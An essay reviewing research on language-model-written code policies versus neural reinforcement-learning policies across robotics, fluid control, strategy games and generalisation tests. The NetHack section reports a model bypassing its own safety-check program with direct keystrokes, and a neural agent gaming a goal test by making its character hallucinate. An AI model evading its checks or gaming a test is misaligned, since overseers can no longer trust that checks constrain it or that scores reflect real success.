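At least one of the locomotion programs worked by imitation. Codex had only ten recorded runs of HalfCheetah, so it wrote a program that uses kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to predict an action by comparing the current situation with the recorded ones. It scored 41.0, almost the same as the recordings. With 100 times as much data, Codex improved only to 42.7, while CQL rose from 40.9 to 49.1.

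The Adroit gap comes mostly from one task, turning a pen in the hand. Behaviour cloning scored 110 and 78 on the task's two sets of recordings, and code scored 71 and 30. Code scored close to zero on hammering and opening a door, but so did most of the learned methods.

Maze2D also has continuous actions, but its physics is simple enough to write down. The agent is a ball that earns reward while it stays in a goal area. As the ball nears the goal, the program sets a desired velocity toward the centre, which decreases with distance. It then pushes the ball in proportion to the difference between the desired and current velocities. If the ball overshoots, the desired velocity reverses and the program brakes. In recorded situations where the ball was inside the goal area but moving away from its centre, the program pushed against the motion 99.9% of the time, compared with 29% for the recorded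 actions.

The source code mattered a lot in Kitchen, where programs written without it averaged 51, about level with behaviour cloning and slightly below IQL. The AntMaze result is more surprising because code beat the best learned method even though Ant has eight motors. Codex could see from the recordings how Ant walks, and a program can easily plan a route through a maze. But the programs were unreliable. On one of the large-maze datasets, the three programs averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 38.

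### Controlling fluids

Code has done better at controlling fluids than robots, even though the motion of a fluid is far more complicated. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* covers 13 simulated tasks, such as reducing drag behind a cylinder and steadying a flowing film of liquid. The coding agents had the same number of simulation steps as deep RL. The best program for each task beat the best of three deep RL algorithms on eight tasks, matched it on two and fell short on three. On the seven tasks used to compare agents, Codex's programs scored more than twice as high on average as Gemini 3 Pro's.

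One of the clearest wins was in a channel of turbulent water or air, where the program cut drag by almost 40% and the best network by about 30%. At each point on the walls, the program measures the flow along the channel (u) and the flow toward or away from the wall (v). It rescales both using their average and spread over that wall, then computes

$$\text{action} = 0.21\,u - 0.26\,v$$

It then smooths the result across neighbouring points, subtracts the average and limits the size. This rule needs only two main weights because the same formula works everywhere on the wall. A walking robot lacks this symmetry because a hip and an ankle do different jobs.

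Another program controls a falling film of liquid with five small jets. The sensors are upstream of the jets, so the program detects a wave before it reaches them. The program summarises the wave's shape and waits 11 steps before acting on it. Engineers would recognise this idea, but the researchers had not told the agent to include a delay. Code may suit fluid control better than walking because a good action in fluid control often has a short physical explanation.

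### Programs that read images

More detailed observations can make a program worse. In one of the cylinder tasks, the coding agent received measurements computed from the whole flow instead of readings from a few sensors. The best program's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33, while SAC scored about 0 with the original sensors. The extra measurements gave the agent many more possible rules to try, and few of those rules still worked in further tests. The problem is greater with images, because an image contains thousands of numbers and none of them means much alone.

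In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng's program for VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, uses colour thresholds to find objects in the image. It marks every pixel whose colour falls within a set range, groups touching pixels, and treats each group as a possible enemy or supply item. It treats large dark regions as likely walls and doorways. The program also reads its health, ammunition and number of hits directly as numbers. It then follows simple rules: attack a visible monster, look for supplies when health or ammunition is low, and otherwise explore. It averaged 557 points over ten episodes, with a minimum of 440. Weng gives no score for a neural policy on this task, so the result doesn't show whether code is competitive.

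Working from images seems to lower performance on a simpler VizDoom task, collecting a medical kit at the right moment. A program with direct information about the objects scored about 1.01. The version that had to find the kit on the screen averaged 0.94, but its worst episode scored 0.29.

In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared code policies with PPO on Car Racing, where the policy steers a car using images of 96 × 96 pixels. Their method, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 programs. In each round, it prompts a language model to write a new or improved program based on some of the better ones, often with pictures of how they drove. The model receives these pictures only while writing, and the finished program has to process the game's images itself.

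With GPT-4o-mini and the same number of practice drives as PPO, MLES scored 98.1 out of 100 on the four training tracks, compared with 99.2 for PPO. On ten test tracks, MLES scored 96.4 and PPO 94.5. When Hu and colleagues removed either of the two instructions that used pictures, the training score fell by 12% to 14%. These runs began from a simple program that scored 18, but the stronger GPT-5-mini reached 100 on the training tracks without one. On Lunar Lander, which has readable state, MLES scored slightly higher than PPO in training and slightly lower in testing.

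Car Racing is an easy test of vision, though. The camera looks down on the track, and the road and grass have distinct, fairly uniform colours, so a program can find the edge of the road by comparing pixel values. VizDoom is harder, but it also draws its objects in a limited set of colours. In photographs, the same object can appear in almost any colour, lighting or position, so Weng doubts that pure code could solve ImageNet. He expects a practical robot to use small neural networks for perception and written rules for much of the rest.

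### How robot code depends on its building blocks

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on robot arms. Twelve language models wrote programs for seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to another. The programs called ready-made tools instead of interpreting pixels or setting torques themselves. One tool, a neural network called SAM3, outlines an object that the program names. Another calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a chosen position.

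Fu and colleagues varied how much of the work people had done in advance. In the easiest condition, the simulator gave exact object positions, and the programs could use single commands for multi-step actions such as grasping an object. In the hardest condition, the programs had to combine separate tools for outlining objects, measuring depth, planning a grasp and moving the joints, with no examples of how to use them. The average success rate fell with each step up in difficulty. Some of the added failures came from programs that crashed, and others from programs that ran without errors but failed the task.

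Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs with the same tools and succeeded in 88.5% of trials. No model matched this rate in the hardest condition. The comparison favored the researchers, who could test and debug their programs first, while each model had a single attempt.

The models did better when they received feedback on what had happened and could try again. Printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding camera images directly to the prompt gave worse results than text alone, possibly because models have had little training in reasoning about code and physical scenes together. Using a separate model to describe each change in words worked better.

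Fu and colleagues combined these lessons in CaP-Agent0, which also writes nine candidate programs at a time and saves useful functions for later tasks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that CaP-Agent0, using only the low-level tools, matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. In a separate set of tasks where researchers moved the objects, it performed about as well as π0.5, a trained neural policy for robots. But CaP-Agent0 calls language models during the task, so its results don't show what a finished program could do alone.

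PromptPO's success in Meta-World also depended on a building block, the environment's built-in conversion of hand movements into joint movements. When such a conversion exists, a language model can write the part of the policy that people would normally describe in words. *CaP-X* proposes keeping this division, with code handling the order of steps and recovery from mistakes, and trained networks handling fine motor control.

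## Whether code policies keep up as tasks grow

Joint torques and raw images cause trouble for code even on small tasks. Premise 2 raises a separate question: if code works on a small task, does it still work on a bigger one? A task can grow in at least five ways:

- It can have more rules, so the program has to deal with more kinds of situation.
- It can contain more objects or units.
- It can last longer, so that more steps separate a decision from its result.
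- Its observations can become harder to read.
- Its opponents can become stronger.

A program may handle one kind of growth easily and fail at another. A loop that sorts four cubes can also sort forty, but each new type of unit in a strategy game may need its own code.

### More rules

Each year, Tsinghua University holds a programming competition with a new game. Contestants read the rules, write a program that plays the game and improve it by challenging other entries on a leaderboard. AAArena, the benchmark in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, reuses 12 of these games and 1,920 of the contestants' programs to test coding agents.

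An agent receives the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the 40th-ranked entry. It cannot read the other programs. It may play up to 128 matches against opponents of its choice, each with a detailed replay, and may test its program against the whole pool up to 16 times. It has no limit on thinking time or number of edits. Its score is its best rating from the full tests, and a run ends early if the program reaches first place.

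The ratings use the Elo system, familiar from chess. A program rated $r$ should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r)/400}}$$

points per match against an opponent rated $r_j$, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 10 matches in 11. First place means that no archived program has a higher rating. It doesn't mean that the new program beats the old leader when the two meet.

To compare the games, the Tsinghua researchers rewrote each game's rules in the same formal language and counted the elements in each description. They then tested seven configurations, each a language model with software for editing and running files. The table gives the median rank over three runs for the strongest configuration, Claude Opus 5.5, and for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

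| Game | Size of rules | Archived programs | Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 4 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 2 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 17 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 26 |
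| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 9 |

Opus 5.5 took first place in six of the twelve games, and no configuration took first place in the other six. It took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest, AquaWar. If rule length made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

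The link between long rules and weaker results is therefore suggestive but uncertain. The games with longer rules also have more than twice as many archived programs on average (222 against 98), which makes first place harder to reach. Results are much more even relative to the size of the pool. Opus 5.5 still ranked above 93% of the entries in LOTA, its worst game. The size of the rules is also a poor guide to difficulty. By the same count, chess scores 1,551 and Go scores 501, which is lower than any game in the table.

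Tripling GLM-5.3's practice budget in four games helped little. Its rank stayed at 17 in Generals and 22 in LOTA, and rose from 26 to 19 in Miracle and from 9 to 6 in AntWar2. Opus 5.5 did better in all four games with the original budget. The two models ran in different software, but the comparison suggests that GLM-5.3's programs stalled because of the model's ability, not a lack of matches.

Dorado is a game with many rules, in which players mine gold, hire and upgrade heroes, and attack each other's bases. GLM-5.3's program for it began at rank 41. It reached rank 14 after the agent changed it to stop counting dead miners as busy, spread the living ones over different mines and track when each mine was open. It rose to rank 3 after the agent concentrated upgrades on two heroes, and to rank 2 after a change to the rules for counterattacks. Along the way, two other changes sent it down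 to ranks 46 and 43, and the agent went back to its best version each time.

The 84 best programs, one for each configuration and game, are mostly simple. On average, if-then rules and weighted scoring of options make up 79% of their decision code. Only seven use more than a tenth of that code to look ahead through possible moves and replies. This may be one reason for the ceiling in the harder games. *AutoHarness* tests complete code policies only on single-player games, because reasoning about an opponent often requires this kind of search during play.

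AAArena compares model-written code with programs that people wrote for a university competition. Nobody trained a deep RL policy on these games for the study, so a neural policy might rank far higher than the code's 15th place in LOTA, or lower.

### More objects and new mechanisms

A robot fetching a block from behind a pile of others must decide which ones to move, in what order, and how to move its arm without hitting anything. Roboticists call this *task and motion planning*. It gets harder with every added object, because each one can obstruct a path or a grasp.

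In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for 28 simulated environments of this kind. Each agent could experiment in the simulator but not see its source code, and had a budget of $20 per program. The finished program received the exact positions of all objects and had to solve 100 new cases that differed in the number, shape and placement of objects. The table gives the average success rates.

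| Environments | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, geometry only | 96% | 99% |
| Two-dimensional, with physics | 92% | 97% |
| Three-dimensional, geometry only | 90% | 93% |
| Three-dimensional, with physics | 45% | 65% |
| Three older planning problems | 78% | almost 100% |

The benchmarks include expert-built planners for 16 of the environments. In those environments, the planners solved 47% of cases, compared with 82% for programs written by Opus 5 and 95% for those written by GPT-6 Astra. As the number of objects grew, the planners took longer and solved fewer cases, while the programs kept a higher success rate. In environments with varying numbers of objects, a planner needed 29 seconds of computation per case, while Opus's programs needed 2.1 seconds and Astra's needed 0.5 seconds. The planners start a new search for each case, whereas a program can use what all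 the cases have in common, for instance by working out which obstacles block the route and ignoring the rest.

Adding objects can also expose a wrong guess. In one environment, the robot sorts cubes into bins, and the agent must infer from rewards and pictures which cube belongs where. Astra's programs chose a bin based on each cube's position in the list of objects, which worked with four cubes but failed in every case with twenty. When given the source code, Astra wrote programs that read each cube's correct bin, and the average rose from 43% to 95%.

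Sweeping and pouring many small objects remain largely unsolved. Astra's programs succeeded in 3% of cases on a simple sweeping task and 14% on a three-dimensional pouring task, and access to the source code raised these figures only to 44% and 42%. The difficulty lies in the contact between objects, much as it does for walking robots. Merler and colleagues compared code with hand-built planners and other ways of generating programs, so their results don't show how a trained network would perform with more objects.

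A task can also grow by requiring a new mechanism, such as a memory or a route planner. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents 128 practice episodes on each of 16 standard tasks. Some of the tasks mainly require finding the right numbers for a simple controller, while others, such as driving from images or finding the key to a locked door, require the agent to invent a new mechanism. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best score by any of the agents. All four agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.99 on the tasks that mainly require finding the right numbers. On the tasks that require a new mechanism, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.00 and GPT-5.5 0.98, while MiniMax-M3 averaged 0.19 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.03.

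The weaker agents did try new structures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restructured its programs 132 times on these tasks, but only 3% of the changes produced a new best score. GPT-5.5 restructured its programs 37 times, and 41% of the changes produced a new best. GPT-5.5's programs for these tasks averaged 68 branches, compared with about 9 on the tasks that need tuning.

However, the top of this scale is only the best score among four agents. The highest return in the driving task was 604, while a complete lap earns more than 900. Each agent also had only one run per task. Wang and colleagues left out deep RL because its usual algorithms need far more than 128 episodes. The experiment therefore shows that tasks needing new mechanisms distinguish agents that write strong policies from those that write weak ones, but it can't show whether code policies keep up with neural networks.

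### Observations that are harder to read

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, tested code policies on games not chosen to suit them. They collected browser games from the web and set aside 50 of them, with 287 tasks. For each game, a coding agent wrote one program, which could read as named quantities anything a person could see or infer from the screen. Jiang and colleagues accepted a program if it completed at least two of the game's tasks and more than a quarter of them.

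Seven of the 50 games got no accepted program, so code covered 245 of the 287 tasks. The seven included Celeste Classic 2, which demands precise jumps, and Mindustry Classic, in which the player builds supply lines and defences. Jiang and colleagues also tested vision models that look at screenshots and choose each action while the game waits. The best of four such models made some progress in all seven games, from 8% in William and Sly to 61% in Petal Quest. The programs did far better on other games, averaging 100% progress in racing games, against 18% for the best vision model, and 80% in rhythm games, against 33%.

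Five different models wrote the accepted programs, so some of the seven failures may come from weaker models. Others may come from missing information. In a separate experiment with Where the Water Flows, the program completed none of the seven tasks because it could not read the terrain, which better code would not have fixed. When the coding agent asked for the missing quantities, a second agent added the terrain, platforms and movable objects to the program's input, and the program then completed four. Code policies depend on someone turning the scene into named quantities, and that work grows as scenes get richer.

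### Longer games

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a classic test of long sequences of actions. The player explores a maze of underground rooms and must cross the first room, past ladders and a rolling skull, to fetch a key before earning any points. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng describes a first search that brought the player closer to the key but never earned a point. A later run by Codex reached 400 points, which the game awards for taking the key and opening one door. The human reference score is about 4,750.

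The program that scored those 400 points plays back 86 *macro-actions*, each a short series of button presses, over 1,769 steps with almost no input from the screen. This works because the game unfolds identically each time. Weng regards it as a counterexample to simple if-then policies. The moves have to match the game's timing, and the program needs a way to recover and rejoin the plan after a mistake. Weng suggests that such games need reusable macro-actions, search and long-term memory. The deep RL agents Agent57 and MEME have done much better, both passing the human reference on this game.

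Some developers leave the long-term plan to a language model. The agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) act only through programs, but they write those programs during play. An agent might write a few lines of code to walk to a spot and mine the nearby iron, read what happened, and then write the next few. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. This approach is not a code policy, because the model decides what to do next throughout the game.

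A finished program can nevertheless carry out a long plan alone. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, a basic interface and an empty file, with no stated time limit. The finished program then played new games without calling a model. One game was Freeciv, an open-source version of Civilization in which players found cities, develop technology and conquer rivals, often over several hours. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra won all 48 test games against one built-in opponent at normal difficulty.

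Task length alone therefore doesn't explain why code failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Freeciv gives a program the game state directly and many intermediate results to learn from, such as a lost settler or a captured city, while Montezuma's Revenge gives an agent images and a long stretch without reward. The models that wrote the code also differed, since Weng used GPT-5.4.

### Stronger opponents

Huang and Xiao also had agents write programs for full StarCraft II. A full game requires an economy, scouting and an army, whereas the small battles in which code beat QMIX require only fighting. Their third test was a *roguelike*, a game of exploring a dungeon with random layouts. Huang and Xiao wrote the game themselves and never published it, so no model could have seen a solution. The table gives the average share of new games that the programs won.

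| Game | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished roguelike | 39% | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, Elite opponent | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, Cheater: Insane opponent | not reported | 0% | 69% |
| Freeciv, one normal opponent | not reported | 5% | 100% |

StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponent, Cheater: Insane, receives extra resources and sees the whole map. Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against it, so results still varied widely from one attempt to the next.

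These built-in opponents are weak by the standards of deep RL. Strong amateurs can beat them, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's neural agent, reached Grandmaster level in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. According to *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), AlphaStar relied on huge amounts of human play and on training against a league of its own versions. Huang and Xiao's programs needed neither, but they have not played AlphaStar or ranked humans. Their results show fast progress against increasingly strong opponents, but even the strongest of these is well below the best neural policy.

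The gap is wider in Dota 2, a team strategy game. OpenAI Five, a team of neural policies, beat the reigning world champions in 2019, and nobody seems to have published a code policy that competes at that level. The same is true of drone racing, where Swift, a system with a neural policy, beat three champion pilots in 2022. Engineers had long written racing controllers by hand, using models of the drone's physics. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song and colleagues compared such controllers with a network trained by deep RL, and the network flew better. They attribute its advantage to a better objective. The network learned directly to get through the gates quickly, while the hand-built controllers planned a path and then tried to follow it.

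### The case against: the bitter lesson and chess

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect code to fall behind. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, and had then lost to general methods that could use more computation. Applied to code policies, the argument runs as follows:

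- Search and learning improve with more computation, while built-in knowledge soon stops helping.
- Computation keeps getting cheaper.
- A code policy consists of built-in knowledge.
- So neural policies will pull ahead as tasks and budgets grow.

The third step is the weakest. A language model, itself trained at enormous scale, now supplies the knowledge that people used to write rule by rule, and the revision loop is a search that can use more computation. Sutton's lesson might therefore favour code policies, because each better model can write better policies. But in AAArena, two of the four programs did not improve at all when the budget was tripled, even though the search had more feedback.

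The finished program may also need to be long. Code can express anything a network can, since a programmer could copy the network's weights into a file, but short programs are more limited. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so they can represent only that many different policies. If good play depends on millions of small, unrelated facts, no short program contains them all. How much this matters depends on whether the task has a compact solution. CartPole does, as its two-line rule shows, but ImageNet, the task in Weng's remark, probably doesn't.

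Chess is the clearest case of a hand-written policy reaching this limit. Stockfish, the leading chess program, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. It scored them with hand-written rules about material, pawns, king safety and much else until 2020, when version 12 added a small neural network with about ten million weights. Version 12 won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. In 2024 the developers removed the hand-written scoring altogether.

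Stockfish's search is still ordinary code, and its first networks learned from positions that the old rules had scored. Chess is therefore better evidence for combining code with networks than for replacing code entirely. But the network took over the evaluation of positions, where people had written down most of their knowledge of the game. The value of a pawn depends on nearly everything else on the board, and a network can fit many more of these interactions than people can list.

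### The case for: NetHack

Hand-written code has beaten neural agents at NetHack, a much larger game than most of those used in this field. The player descends through a randomly generated dungeon of some fifty levels, fights hundreds of kinds of monster and must recover an amulet from the bottom. The 2021 NetHack Challenge was open to any kind of agent, and the best hand-written bot, AutoAscend, had a median score more than four times that of the best neural agent. Programmers can directly use what players have recorded over decades about each item and monster, while a network that learns by trial and error has to discover it in games where one mistake can end thousands of steps of progress.

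The competition shows that rules can beat networks on a large task, but no entry came close to winning the game. The result also reflects how much training competitors had the resources for in 2021, which was far less than AlphaStar received.

By 2026 researchers were using NetHack mainly to test language models that reason during play. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a case in which the model, Claude Opus 5.5, also wrote a control program that refuses risky prayers. Prayer heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and enough time has passed since its last prayer. In an early game, the model bypassed the program, prayed through direct keystrokes and died with 576 points. In a later game, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died. A code policy with this rule could not bypass it, because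 no model would be choosing actions during play.

There seems to be no recent contest between a code policy and a trained network on NetHack, and existing scores are hard to compare. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on the game, uses a separate measure of progress because a high score doesn't always mean an agent is closer to winning. Tests of specific goals can also mislead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a neural agent that appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of games. The agent had learned to make its own character hallucinate so that something else looked like the Oracle, and the test counted this as success.

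### Whether upkeep was the real obstacle

Weng offers a different explanation for the history that Sutton describes. In Weng's view, hand-written rules failed because they were hard to maintain, and coding agents make maintenance easy. This view depends on three claims: the rules themselves were strong enough, coding agents make maintenance much easier, and maintenance stays manageable as programs grow.

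The historical evidence for the claim that rules were strong enough is mixed. XCON, a program that configured computer orders in the 1980s, was useful for years but grew to roughly 10,000 rules and needed a permanent staff to keep it current. AutoAscend also supports Weng's claim. Stockfish is the best evidence against it, because its rules were so well maintained. From 2013, volunteers' computers tested each proposed change in thousands of games, and the developers kept only changes that passed. A learned evaluation still overtook the rules. A coding agent might have found better rules than people did, but in chess at least, poor maintenance doesn't explain why the rules were overtaken.

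Coding agents clearly make maintenance cheaper. An average session on Huang and Xiao's roguelike cost about $15 with GPT-6 Astra and $73 with Claude Fable 5, and covered experiments, diagnosis and repairs that would have taken dozens of hours to program by hand. The agents are also improving quickly, as the steps from Opus 4.8 to Astra show. In Merler and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56% of the cases for which a planner existed, and its successor, Astra, solved 95% at a higher reasoning setting.

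Weng proposes that an agent can handle only so much coupling complexity. On this account, good tests raise the limit, but a program that only grows will eventually exceed it, so the agent also has to keep merging old patches into simpler rules. The idea helps to test whether maintenance stays manageable, because if coupling is what stops progress, late edits should break more than early ones.

Huang and Xiao replayed more than 4,000 saved versions of the roguelike programs on the same 80 dungeons. Late in a session, edits almost never enabled a program to solve a dungeon for the first time. They mostly restored its ability to solve dungeons that an earlier version had solved and a later one had failed. But over time, edits less often made a program fail dungeons it had been solving, so something other than a growing tangle of rules stopped the programs from improving. This supports Weng's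 view, though only for a game small enough to fit in one file.

Forgetting can be much worse when one program has to serve several kinds of task. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, studied this in *harnesses*, the software that surrounds a language model and manages its tools, instructions and checks. Like a game policy, a harness is a program that a coding agent revises after reading about failures. Two automatic methods first improved a harness for repairing faulty code, then revised it further for a different task.

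| Method | Repair success after improvement | After further revision for writing tests | After further revision for adding features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 96% | 0% | about 68% |
| Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% | 32% |

A single rule could cause the collapse. The harness revised for writing tests rejected any answer that changed other files. Repairing code requires changing those files, so every repair failed. When Zhao and colleagues added only this kind of check to the best repair harness, its success fell from 96% to 0%. Changing the order of work lowered success to 66%, and adding rules about time limits had no effect.

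The result doesn't refute Weng's claim, because the methods tested each revision only on the new job. Weng proposes keeping old abilities as regression tests, and a single old repair task would have exposed the rule that caused the failure. In an earlier version of the experiment, a harness learned to apply different rules to the two jobs, but it told them apart by a fixed phrase in the test-writing instructions. Zhao and colleagues no longer saw such branches after they varied the wording.

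Rerunning old tests takes longer as tasks grow. Coding agents have made editing easy, but checking whether an edit broke something can still take a whole game. A roguelike game takes seconds, so an agent can replay dozens after each edit. A Freeciv game takes minutes to hours, so agents test less. In five of six Freeciv sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol finished without testing its final program in a complete new game. One of its sessions lasted about 190 hours and produced about 300 versions, but the final program lost all 16 test games. Two other sessions on the same task won 12 and 16.

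## How code policies behave when conditions change

Most of the scores so far come from tests that kept the physics, the observations and the number of units the same as during development. An agent working on its own will eventually meet different conditions. Researchers call success under those conditions *out-of-distribution generalisation*, and since 2018 several groups have reported that programs are better at it than neural networks. If these reports are right, code policies could be worth using even on tasks where they score lower than networks. A developer might well prefer a program that drives 13% slower than a network if the network crashes on unfamiliar roads.

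### Where the claim comes from

Verma and colleagues first claimed that programs handle new conditions better than neural networks, based on their racing experiments. On four tracks new to both, the network crashed every time and the programs finished their laps. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported similar results with a newer method, and decision trees did better than networks but worse than full programs. In 2020, Inala and colleagues reported that programs for leaving a parking space also worked in tighter spaces. A year later, Trivedi and colleagues reported that some programs for Karel, a toy grid robot, still worked on 100 × 100 grids after being learned on grids no larger than 12 × 12.

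There is also good evidence that neural policies are fragile. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games in ways that should not make them harder, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. People who had briefly practised the originals scored higher on 13 of the 15 changed games. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

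In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height, so an agent can learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball. It then plays well until the opponent behaves differently.

Decision trees lost only about 20% overall in these tests, but most gameplay changes still hurt them. Earlier work had also found that readable agents learned the same Pong shortcut, so a readable form doesn't prevent shortcuts, though it does make them easier to find. Ahmed and colleagues' Pong program uses only the ball and its own paddle, so a reader can rule out this shortcut in seconds.

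### Giving networks the same advantages

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the racing, Karel and parking experiments had favoured programs for reasons unrelated to how the policies were represented. They repeated all three experiments with neural policies that drove more cautiously or received less input.

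In the racing simulator TORCS, they thought the programs survived new tracks because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta\, V\cos\theta \;-\; |V\sin\theta| \;-\; V\,|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The earlier work used β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the reward for progress but leaves the penalties unchanged. A car moving straight ahead at speed 10, with $d$ = 0.3, earns 10 − 3 = 7 under the original reward and 5 − 3 = 2 under the cautious one.

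| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 networks finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Lap times are in minutes and seconds. With the cautious reward, most networks finished on the new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs. However, only 13 of 30 networks had learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 had learned Aalborg. A developer would notice those failures before using the car anywhere else, so they mean more training but don't make the finished driver more dangerous.

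In Karel, the programs could sense only the squares around the robot, while one of the earlier networks received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same limited input as the programs, plus a record of its own last action. The network needs that record because a staircase looks the same to the robot on the way up and on the way down. The table gives average returns on 100 × 100 grids, where a return of 1 means a complete solution.

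| Karel task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with the narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

An agent with a narrow view can learn to follow the right-hand wall of a maze, which works at any size. An agent that sees the whole grid can learn many more patterns that hold only on small grids. An earlier, more complex network with a narrow view and a built-in memory had mostly failed, so the narrow view was not enough on its own.

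In the parking task, programs and networks were both trained with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, then tested with gaps of 11 to 12. The networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%. The programs' rate fell less, from 26% to 16%, but they ended up no better than the networks. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, compared with none of 15 networks, but this is weak evidence for programs. If each network also had a 1 in 15 chance of a perfect record, there would still be about a 36% chance that none of the 15 achieved one.

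*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (ICML 2026 version) concludes that suitably trained networks can match or exceed programs on these three benchmarks. It also states that any kind of policy can generalise only if some policy of that kind works in the new conditions (*expressivity*) and the search or training method can find it (*discoverability*). On the benchmarks, both programs and networks could express a good solution, but the networks' original training methods didn't find it.

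On this account, programs should have an advantage when a task needs something that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Both are ordered lists that a program can use to track the places it has yet to explore. Rajabpour and colleagues propose SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall no longer works well. They used a language model and an evolutionary search to write a Python program for it. After 21 rounds, the program contained *breadth-first search*, a standard method that uses a queue to explore all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. The program solved every test maze at 20 × 20 and at 100 × 100, while a PPO network with a memory had average scores of only 0.09 and 0.11.

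The published program in this comparison reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position, although the task is supposed to let the agent sense only nearby squares. The comparison's designers found the same kind of flaw in earlier work. The test shows that a language model can supply a general algorithm when the program has the map, but not that a program explores an unknown maze better than a network.

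### Eight changes to Flappy Bird

Newer tests use Python programs written by language models, which can easily express queues, maps and many other things that older policy languages lacked. Ahmed and colleagues tested three such programs on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls under gravity, rises when the player flaps and must pass through gaps between pipes. On the ordinary game, their method used 21,419 environment steps to produce a controller that survived a full test of 20,000 steps. PPO needed 2 million steps to play comparably well.

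The three controllers were then tested under eight changes to gravity, air drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap size. All three survived the full test without edits under four of these changes: stronger gravity, gravity that increased partway through, added drag and a narrower gap.

The published controller suggests why. It measures the distance between the upper and lower pipes instead of storing a fixed gap size, and it keeps a safety margin of a quarter of that distance, or 20 pixels if that is larger. It also checks the bird's height at every step, so if stronger gravity pulls the bird down sooner, the program flaps sooner.

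When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its logic and used a search procedure to refit its numbers in the changed game, without calling the language model. Excluding reversed gravity, refitting restored full survival in three of the five failures and improved the other two.

Refitting the published program's numbers could not make it work under reversed gravity. When the bird is too high, the program does nothing and lets gravity bring it down. With gravity reversed, doing nothing sends the bird higher. Refitting can change the height that counts as too high, but the program will still do nothing above that height. A careful reader could have predicted this failure from the code, which slightly supports premise 4.

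Ahmed and colleagues report these tests only for code, so they don't show whether a PPO network would have coped better or worse.

### Smaller views and different armies

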